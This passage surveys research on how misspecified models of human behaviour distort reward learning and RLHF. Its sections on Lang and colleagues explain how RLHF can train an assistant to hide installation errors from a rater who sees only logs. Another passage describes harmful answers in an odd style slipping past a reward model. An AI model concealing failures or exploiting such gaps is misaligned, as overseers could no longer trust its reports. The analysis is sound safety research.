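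The same thing happened when a simulated driver merged between two cars and the AI had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the weight, so the AI's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would have gotten by guessing. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true weight. These drivers were easier to tell apart because those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, so an AI shouldn't necessarily copy the behavior that it learns the most from.

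Chan and colleagues also proved that Boltzmann-rational behavior can be more informative than perfectly rational behavior by an arbitrarily large margin. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so the choice provides no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a different probability for each θ. The proof assumes that the AI knows these probabilities exactly, but in practice it can need many observations to estimate them. With β = 1, the person would pick the worthless action about seven times in a thousand if θ is 5, and two or three times in a thousand if θ is 6.

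### What it costs to assume Boltzmann rationality

When Chan and colleagues made the AI treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences were worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior. The drop in inference quality from using the wrong model was far larger than any difference between correctly modeled biases.

Their example is again a myopic person on the icy grid, this time one who plans at most four steps ahead. The person can plan a route to the prize at the bottom but not to the one at the top, so they walk to the bottom. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality assumes the person weighed both prizes, and concludes that the bottom one can't be worth much less than the top one.

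A simplified version, without slipping or discounting, shows how harmful this is. Suppose each prize is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 25 equally likely combinations, and the person walks to the near prize whenever it is worth more than 0. An AI with the right model learns only that the near prize is worth something. It gives each of the 20 remaining combinations a probability of 1 in 20, so its log loss is 3.0, compared with 3.2 before it saw the person's choice. An AI that assumes β = 10 becomes almost certain that the near prize is worth at least as much as the far one. If the near prize is really worth 1 and the far one 4, it gives that combination a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion. Its log loss averages 7.7 over the 20 combinations, more than twice what it was before the AI saw the choice.

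In many of the simulations, an AI that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even modeling a myopic person with the wrong kind of myopia helped, such as assuming a steep discount factor when the person actually planned a limited number of steps ahead. Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward doesn't apply here, because the simulated AI was choosing from a short list of ordinary rewards. Chan and colleagues add that a rough model is enough only to beat the Boltzmann assumption, and that the AI needs a precise model to get the extra information a bias can provide.

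### Options the person never considered

An AI often has to guess which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when it guesses wrong. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

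They sorted such errors by how the AI's list of options relates to the person's and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person. They left out cases where the person picks an option missing from the AI's list, because the AI can then tell that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default. For each class they ran 24 simulations of people demonstrating routes on grids with lava. Regret is the reward the AI lost compared with an AI that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the error helped.

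| Class | Options the AI assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to what the AI did. The high average regret for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

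Freedman and colleagues proved that A1 and A2 cancel exactly if the person would choose the same thing from either list. Swapping the two lists then turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This result has little bearing on real errors, which are rarely symmetric. For example, a designer who forgets that shoppers overlook things will make the same mistake every time.

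The B3 disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the AI's list. Suppose someone dislikes lava, so that each square of it on a route costs them 1. They know of two routes, which cross six and seven squares of lava, and they take the one with six. The AI has never heard of the seven-square route, and it wrongly believes that the person could have taken a route with three squares or one with four. It gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that the person avoids lava and that the person seeks it out at a gain of 1 per square. With β = 1, the probabilities of the observed choice are

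- avoids lava: exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−4) + exp(−3)] = 0.035;
- seeks lava: exp(6) / [exp(6) + exp(4) + exp(3)] = 0.844.

The AI ends up 96% sure that the person likes lava. With the right list of options, it would have been 73% sure of the opposite. Watching the person take the same route again makes the error worse, because each repetition multiplies the odds by another 24.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the AI a long list of options, since that makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. In the lava example, adding the seven-square route to the AI's list helps, but the AI still assigns an 88% probability to the person liking lava. A longer list doesn't remove the two good routes that the person didn't know about, which cause the error. The peanut example is also a B2 error. The shopper noticed only one bag, and it would still be the worst option on a longer list if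 all the others were better.

A fairly natural bias had a similar effect in another of their simulations. The AI treated the goal as one feature of the grid among several, but the person assumed that every route had to end there. The person therefore never considered avoiding the lava by skipping the goal, and instead demonstrated a long route through lava. The AI took this as a rejection of the lava-free route and inferred a badly wrong reward.

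### Feedback from people with false beliefs

People can also know their options but be wrong about where those options lead. Theorists had long assumed that such beliefs shape the feedback people give to AI systems. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates.

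Participants helped plan routes for an elf crossing a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. Pictures showed the ground as either dry grass or ice. Each participant then read one of two randomly assigned messages, which described the ground either as stable or as so slippery that the elf might slide into a hole from any neighboring tile. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge of the holes, and then gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that interrupted a plan and forced a new one. They never saw the elf walk, so they could not check whether the message was true.

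Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. The effects they report for the message add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in this score, both for participants who saw grass and for those who saw ice. Participants' own ratings of the risk mediated 0.59 of the shift on grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). They found no sign that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't remove it.

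The effect of the message is solid because the researchers assigned it at random. How much of that effect went through beliefs is less certain, because they did not assign the ratings at random, and people who see danger at an edge may be cautious for other reasons too. Some participants may have just done what the message seemed to ask for, though Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route. The messages were also blunter than most real misunderstandings.

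The trial did not train an AI on the feedback, but the rewards behind the routes imply how an AI would have to interpret it. Each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100. On slippery ground, the chance of slipping into a hole from a tile beside it is one in three. Someone who believes the ground is slippery therefore expects to lose about 33 on such a tile, which justifies a long detour. An AI that believes the ground is stable, and assumes the person does too, can explain the detour only by a dislike of those tiles or a preference for longer routes.

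### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

Since the right bias makes such a difference, an AI might try to learn the bias and the reward together. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behavior fits any reward if the planner that turns the reward into behavior is free to vary. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both its planner and its reward. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the reversed planner and reward, and it favors some even stranger explanations.

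Take a complete record of what a person does in every situation. Three absurd explanations fit it perfectly:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the recorded behavior regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for each recorded action and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for each recorded action and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

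Each of these absurd explanations can be written as the record of behavior plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the record, because running the explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the record. These explanations are therefore among the simplest.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must contain information that the behavior doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation has to separate the influence of taste from that of the irrelevant number in every offer, and the offers alone don't determine how to do this. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, but they prove their result about the absurd explanations, assuming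 a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program, but they would have to know that explanation beforehand.

Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Even a fairly modest assumption, that people take the best action more often than any other, rules out the third explanation. Ruling out the second, under which every action a person takes is the best one, requires another assumption, perhaps that people care mostly about outcomes and not about the actions themselves. But this agreement between people has limits. In a classic experiment on choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational,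 and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

### Learning the bias from other evidence

Evidence other than behavior can also decide between explanations that fit the behavior equally well. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) replaced the fixed human model with a differentiable planner, a neural network that plans and is adjusted to fit observed behavior. They used one planner for many tasks, assuming that a person's bias stays the same across them.

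Having many tasks isn't enough, because an explanation that reverses both the planner and the reward fits all of them. One version of the method therefore trains the planner on tasks with known rewards. This rules out a planner that ignores the reward, because it can't predict how behavior changes from one known reward to another, and a reversed planner, because it predicts the wrong actions. The other version, which needs no known rewards, starts with a near-rational planner and adjusts the planner and the rewards together, which favors explanations where the person is reasonably competent.

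Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so much worse than an exact algorithm that the loss far exceeded the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a middle ground between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. The failure came more from the limits of neural planners in 2019 than from the idea of learning a bias, and Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that an accurate planner would bring large gains.

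It is easier to learn one specific kind of error. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine assumed that people act sensibly given their beliefs about how their actions affect the environment, and estimated those beliefs first. Their simulated users had the controls mixed up. Standard IRL could not recover the rewards from these users' demonstrations, but it could once the human model included the estimated beliefs. An AI might also ask real people what they believe. The risk ratings in Shaheen and colleagues' trial helped to predict the feedback, so an AI could use them to help separate fear of slipping from dislike of edges, although a single rating captured only part of the effect.

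All of these methods still need someone to supply a fact about the person. In a game, the experimenter sets the reward. In other settings, someone has to say what the person wanted on the training tasks, or trust what the person says they believe. These assumptions are often safe, but they are still normative.

### Tolerating imperfect demonstrators

Two approaches from 2026 don't try to identify the bias at all. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the Boltzmann formula and ask only for a limit on how badly each person performs. Let ε_k be the declared limit for demonstrator k. A reward function r is feasible if, for every k,

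(the most that anyone could earn under r) − (what demonstrator k earns under r) ≤ ε_k.

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of feasible rewards can shrink but not grow. Kim and colleagues proved that this set can narrow toward the rewards that make the truly best behavior optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

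The first test used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. Under the inferred reward, the truly best behavior fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. A standard method that assumes noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treats whatever most demonstrators do as desirable. In a second test, a small language model learned to score arithmetic answers from up to five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools correctly. It scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is below chance.

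Much depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too strict excludes the true reward, while one that is too generous excludes very little, and the proof requires some demonstrators to be close to their limits. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data, but this requires an independent way to recognize good performance.

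Even correct limits leave absurd rewards in the feasible set. A reward that is the same for every action makes every demonstrator optimal, so no demonstration can exclude it. Kim and colleagues assume that the demonstrators do much better than a baseline policy, and they avoid this reward by choosing the feasible one under which the demonstrators outperform the baseline most. The demonstrators' mistakes also have to differ. If everyone overlooks the same shortcut, adding demonstrators won't reveal it, and biases such as impatience are widely shared.

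Villin and colleagues, whose AI chooses the environments where an expert demonstrates a task, keep a Boltzmann-like human model and allow the expert to deviate from it slightly. The expert must act exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one, and that reward must be the same in every environment. A wrong β satisfies this condition because it only rescales the reward, but myopia generally doesn't. For example, someone who plans four steps ahead appears not to want a prize five steps away, but goes straight for it in a maze where a missing wall brings it within three steps.

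The requirement that the two rewards be "close" is also strict. The proof requires them to be within 1 / [β B H(H + 1)] of each other, where B is an upper bound on the size of the reward's features and H is the number of steps in the task. With β = 1, B = 1 and ten steps, that distance is 1/110. If the reward parameters have length 1 and the demonstrations can reveal all of them, the AI's β must be right to within about 1%.

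The choice of environments can make the AI more dependent on its human model. In tests with 100 random mazes, the method often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert moved at random in these mazes, so the AI could infer that all the reachable squares were worth the same. A real person might search along the walls for a gap, or give up and stand still, and the AI would conclude that they liked the squares where they spent their time.

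## Errors in the model of human comparisons

RLHF trains chatbots on a reward that developers infer from raters' comparisons of two answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version. Developers replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, the learned reward r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. They fit this reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to maximize the average of r(x, y) minus τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the chatbot's policy, π_ref is the reference policy it started from, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

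Reinforcement learning can magnify errors in the learned reward, because it moves the chatbot toward answers that the reward model overrates.

### What the Bradley–Terry model leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one reward function, that their choices are transitive, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the reward gap between the two answers. Real raters violate all three assumptions.

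Raters differ in what they value, such as bluntness or gentleness. Even a single rater's preferences can form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to the rater judging different comparisons by different qualities. Someone may prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of rewards fits all three choices. The model also excludes many patterns without cycles. For example, if 73% of choices favor A over B and 73% favor B over C, the model requires that 88% favor A over C.

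The assumption about mistakes fails whenever some comparisons are harder than others. Two long proofs can differ as much in quality as two one-line answers, but raters will misjudge the proofs more often. Raters also usually have to pick a winner even when they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when comparisons can distinguish lasting differences between raters from indifference hidden by forced choices. Raters may split evenly because two equal groups prefer different answers or because no one has a preference, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal rewards in both cases.

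When no reward function fits the choices, the result depends on which pairs of answers the developers asked people to compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimizes the average KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, the weights don't matter if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the fit trades accuracy on rare pairs for accuracy on common ones.

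A reward model can fit comparison data perfectly without measuring what people want. Developers sometimes create comparisons without raters, by taking the "preferred" answer from a good text generator and the "rejected" one from a bad generator. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if the two answers are independent given the prompt, the Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good generator is to write it than the bad one. If the good generator uses more bullet points, the model will reward bullet points whether or not people prefer them.

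*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which a cycle in raters' preferences makes the fitted reward contradict the average log-odds. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. When a and b are compared with c and d, the average log-odds favor a and b, mainly because of the 98% result, yet the Bradley–Terry fit gives a and b the lower average reward. The fitted reward does match the average win rate in these comparisons, which is only 48% for a and b.

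### Raters who want different things

Suppose that 60% of raters gain 1 unit of welfare if the chatbot gives answer A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 10. Choosing A changes their average welfare by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If each rater picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives A a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training favors A.

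Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Here it is the rater's group, but it can also be the instructions the rater received or a passing error of judgment. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need them.

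They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. With two options this is a majority vote, but with three it can overrule the majority. In the following example, 60% of raters value the options in one way and 40% in another:

| Option | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate |
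|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value and beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but RLHF learns that B is best because everyone prefers B to C, which gives B a higher average win rate. The outcome would change if raters compared A with B much more often than either with C. It would also change if the 60% who prefer A falsely said that they preferred C to B, because B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

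Switching to a different voting rule can't solve the problem in general. Suppose the 40% who prefer B lose only 1 from A, instead of 10. The average effect of choosing A is now +0.2, so A is the better answer, but every rater makes the same choices as before. No method can tell the two populations apart from these comparisons alone, however many it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They also found that the fit ranks options by average value if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. The distributions usually differ when one answer matters enormously to a few people.

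Raters' mistakes can help here, because people make fewer of them when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study populations in which each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with a personal reward function. In the first example, the share of comparisons that A wins becomes

0.6 / [1 + exp(−β)] + 0.4 / [1 + exp(10β)].

At β = 1, raters pick A in 44% of comparisons, so B wins. Raters who mildly prefer A often pick B by mistake, while those who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. Once β exceeds about 1.6, the majority who mildly prefer A choose it consistently enough for A to win, so more careful raters lead to a worse result.

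Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case by dividing the highest average value that any policy could achieve by what training achieves, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When each rater makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) × [1 + exp(−β)] / [1 − exp(−β)],

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, the worst ratio for RLHF is at least roughly β for large β and at most of order β². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. In the bad cases, the fit is inaccurate on a pair that raters seldom compared, and the limit leaves the policy little choice except between those two answers. These cases need training comparisons that differ greatly from the reference policy's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

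Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative with no reward model, looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's worst ratio equals the lower bound with or without the limit. It therefore avoids the extra loss from forcing inconsistent choices into one reward function, but it still can't recover how strongly people feel.

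That requires more information from each rater. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers asking the same person to make the same comparison several times, since someone whose answer changes probably has a weak preference. But a rater who remembers the first answer may just repeat it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead records how long each choice takes. It models a rater as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. This makes it possible to estimate the average preference without knowing who made which choice. The method assumes that all raters have the same threshold, so it would treat a careful rater's slow choices as signs of weak preferences even when the preferences are strong.

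A reward model can at least flag answers that raters disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. The reward model's training data didn't indicate which was which. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, and a distributional model that scored answers by their average did so for 32.1%. When the distributional model instead used a value near the bottom of each answer's range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with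 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed answers. The results are for reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues did not use to train a chatbot. Caution is appropriate when one of two goals is safety, but it can also block an answer that most people want and a few mildly dislike. Because the method learns from comparisons, it cannot distinguish a loss of 10 for the minority from a loss of 1.

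### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a single rater with a fixed reward function can give misleading feedback if they can't see everything the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log.

In this model, the AI's work produces a sequence of states s with a true total reward G(s), called the return. The rater sees only observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about which states produced them. The return the rater expects from o is the average of G(s) under this belief. The rater then follows the Boltzmann formula, but compares these expected returns instead of the true ones. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this. If each sequence of states always produces the same observations, RLHF learns G_obs(s), which is how good s looks to the rater, and trains the AI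 to maximize it.

Suppose that half of all attempts to install a package fail. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −2, and a failure with a hidden message −3, because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and leaves the log empty, just as a hidden failure does. An honest attempt is worth 2 on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 1.5. Let p be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure on seeing an empty log. The rater values an empty log at −3p, so attempts that hide errors appear to be worth

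0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3p) = 3 − 1.5p.

This is more than 2 whenever p is below two-thirds, so RLHF will train the assistant to hide its errors unless the rater is quite suspicious.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different failure. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message, so a skeptical rater assumes that the assistant did nothing. The assistant learns to produce a long log that proves its success, although the rater would rather not read it.

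Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its work looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the average amount by which it looks worse. Compared with the policy with the highest true return, a policy that shows deceptive inflation has a higher overestimation error and looks better, while one that shows overjustification has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

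They proved that whenever RLHF with such observations prefers a suboptimal policy to every truly optimal one, the suboptimal policy shows at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The policy from RLHF has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error lower. The theorem holds even without any intent to deceive, and even if the mistaken belief is the only source of error in the rater's choices.

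If developers know the rater's beliefs, they can try to infer the true return from the feedback. Lang and colleagues proved that the feedback and beliefs together determine the return, up to a harmless constant, exactly when every other change to the rewards would affect the feedback. A change has no effect on the feedback if it alters the returns of some state sequences but those alterations average to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation.

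For the assistant that hides errors, some changes to the rewards don't affect how the rater judges any log. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the AI can't learn from feedback whether the rater values the two cases equally. Even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, it may infer a huge reward for succeeding with error messages turned off. In the example with the long log, by contrast, every change to the rewards affects how the rater judges at least one log, so the feedback is sufficient.

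Lang and colleagues tried both examples with a simulated rater, using two levels of suspicion in each. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four cases. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best action in three, though in one of these the feedback didn't determine the return, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that if the feedback does determine the return, the error in the inferred return is at most a constant multiple of the error in the assumed beliefs, provided that error is sufficiently small. The constant can be large when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between outcomes.

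Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every sequence of events in a complex task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs by features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. If the AI's model of the raters included their belief that the hand was holding the ball, the AI could attribute their approval to holding the ball.

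The model of the rater need not use the same features as the rater. Lang and Forré proved that a model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if feedback interpreted under it leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values. These two requirements are in tension, since a more flexible model generally allows more explanations of the same feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea.

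To correct for biased feedback, an AI needs to know which way the bias points as well as which prompts it affects. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) claims that knowing the affected prompts is enough, but its proof contradicts its own assumptions. Suppose that in one possible world A is the better answer and raters pick the better answer 60% of the time. In another, B is better and raters pick the better answer only 40% of the time. Raters choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, so collecting more comparisons on the affected prompts doesn't help the AI learn which answer is better.

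### From a small reward error to a bad policy

Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on comparisons like those it learned from. Reinforcement learning then changes which answers the chatbot gives, and the reward model may be far less accurate on the new ones. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) works out when a low average error guarantees a good policy.

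They measure the error as a share of the range of the true reward, and a policy's regret as a share of the gap in true value between the best and the worst policy. Training data are safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. When the policy simply maximizes the learned reward, data that include every action in every state are safe if

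ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × (range of policy values / range of rewards) × (share of the rarest state–action pair) × L.

This condition is very demanding because it depends on the rarest pair. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the product of the first two factors is at most 0.71. If some answer makes up one in a million of the training data and the regret limit is 10%, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues proved that no condition of this kind can be weaker by more than a factor of √2. If the model of human comparisons is misspecified, more data may never bring the error that low.

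The guarantee fails because a reward model can be accurate on almost all the data but badly wrong on rare cases. If the states and actions that a bad policy visits make up less than ε of the data, the reward model can greatly overrate them and stay within the error limit. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Its training data contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but very few with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model may score harmful answers in that style highly, and reinforcement learning may then teach the chatbot to produce them.

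Better data can't always prevent this. If the error limit is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no states and actions in common, no dataset can cover all of them well enough. With a limit of 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough to make full coverage impossible.

The penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't guarantee safety either. A chatbot that always gives one answer, which the reference policy gives once in a million times, incurs a penalty of τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8τ. If the reward model overrates this answer by much more than that, always giving it earns a higher score despite the penalty. When the reference policy also supplies the answers that raters compare, this answer appears in only about two of every million comparisons. Fluri and colleagues proved that RLHF has no guarantee if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer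 that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Chatbots have so many possible answers that this condition is probably easy to meet.

These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could pass the error test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues call them weak evidence that current alignment methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Experiments provide evidence that the mismatch does occur. In 2023, Gao and colleagues trained policies on a learned reward and scored them with a stronger "gold" reward model. As training moved the policies further from their starting point, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

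### Training with a doubtful reward

A second source of information can reduce the dependence on the human model by correcting its errors. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) train the chatbot to maximize its win rate against the reference policy. They estimate this win rate by combining two methods. One uses a preference model, such as Bradley–Terry, to predict which answers raters would choose. The other uses the raters' actual choices and weights each answer by π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so that answers the new policy gives more often than the reference policy does count for more.

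The combined estimate starts from the preference model's prediction and adds the weighted average of its errors on the real comparisons. If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero and the weights don't matter. If the reference policy is right, the weights are correct and the added term cancels the preference model's bias. With enough data and a penalty that shrinks toward zero, the policy's shortfall therefore disappears if either one is right. When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining shortfall is at most proportional to the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute on the order of 0.01. This helps developers who generated the answers with their own model, because they know the reference policy exactly. It helps less with public datasets that mix answers from several models.

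Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on film reviews, where they knew the true win rate was 0.681. They used random numbers as a deliberately wrong preference model and a model without fine-tuning as a wrong reference policy. The estimate hardly improved after 800 comparisons when both were wrong, but became much more accurate when either was right. They then trained a model to summarize Reddit posts using an inaccurate reference policy. In 57.5% to 98.5% of cases, GPT-4o rated its summaries above those from seven variants of direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. On dialogues, the method beat standard RLHF 57% of the time when both used the same Bradley–Terry reward model.

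The guarantee requires a limit on the weights, which excludes the case that worries Fluri and colleagues. If a policy always gives a one-in-a-million answer, that answer would get a weight of a million. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, but capped weights don't fully correct the preference model. The method also optimizes only for win rate. In the example where A helps 60% of raters slightly and hurts 40% badly, A still has the higher win rate even when the win rate is estimated perfectly. The method also doesn't help if raters approve of an empty log because they can't see the error.

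In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) accept that the learned reward is wrong and try to limit the damage. For each prompt, they consider every set of rewards whose differences from the learned ones add up to at most δ. They then pick the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall against the best policy under the same rewards. Standard distributionally robust optimization instead picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

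For example, suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1 and 0.8, and δ = 1. Always giving the first answer risks a regret of 0.8, because the second might be worth 1.8. Giving the first answer 60% of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 0.48, the minimum. The standard robust method instead gives each answer half the time. It guards against the more frequent answer's true reward being 1 lower than its learned reward, so its choice does not reflect the evidence that the first answer is better.

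With thousands of possible answers, an exact calculation is impossible. Wang and colleagues approximate it by adding a bonus to the reward during training, which shifts the policy toward answers with a high learned reward but a low probability. In their experiment, the policy's score from a separate gold reward model peaked at 1.43. The peak was 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, and 0.79 for the standard robust method. This is good evidence that regret is the better target, although the gold reward model may share some of the learned reward's errors.

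The method protects only against errors within the chosen δ, and a larger δ makes the policy less decisive. In the example with the divided raters, the learned reward favors A by 0.41, while the true average favors B by 3.4. If both are on the same scale, δ must be about 3.8 to cover the error. The resulting policy reduces the average loss from 3.4 to about 1.9, but it still gives A, the worse answer, 55% of the time.

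## Preferences and behavior that change during the interaction

The errors described so far would arise even if people never changed. But people do change over weeks or months of contact with an AI, for at least three reasons. They may still be learning what they like. Their preferences may drift for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as age or a new job. Or the AI's own actions may change what they want. Any of these could explain why a viewer watches more and more crime films, and the viewing record might look the same in all three cases.

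*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that alignment methods can assume a fixed person in two ways. Some adopt one set of values as a permanent target. Others personalize by targeting whatever preferences the AI currently infers. Personalization ignores how the user came to have those preferences, even though it looks more flexible.

### People who are still learning what they like

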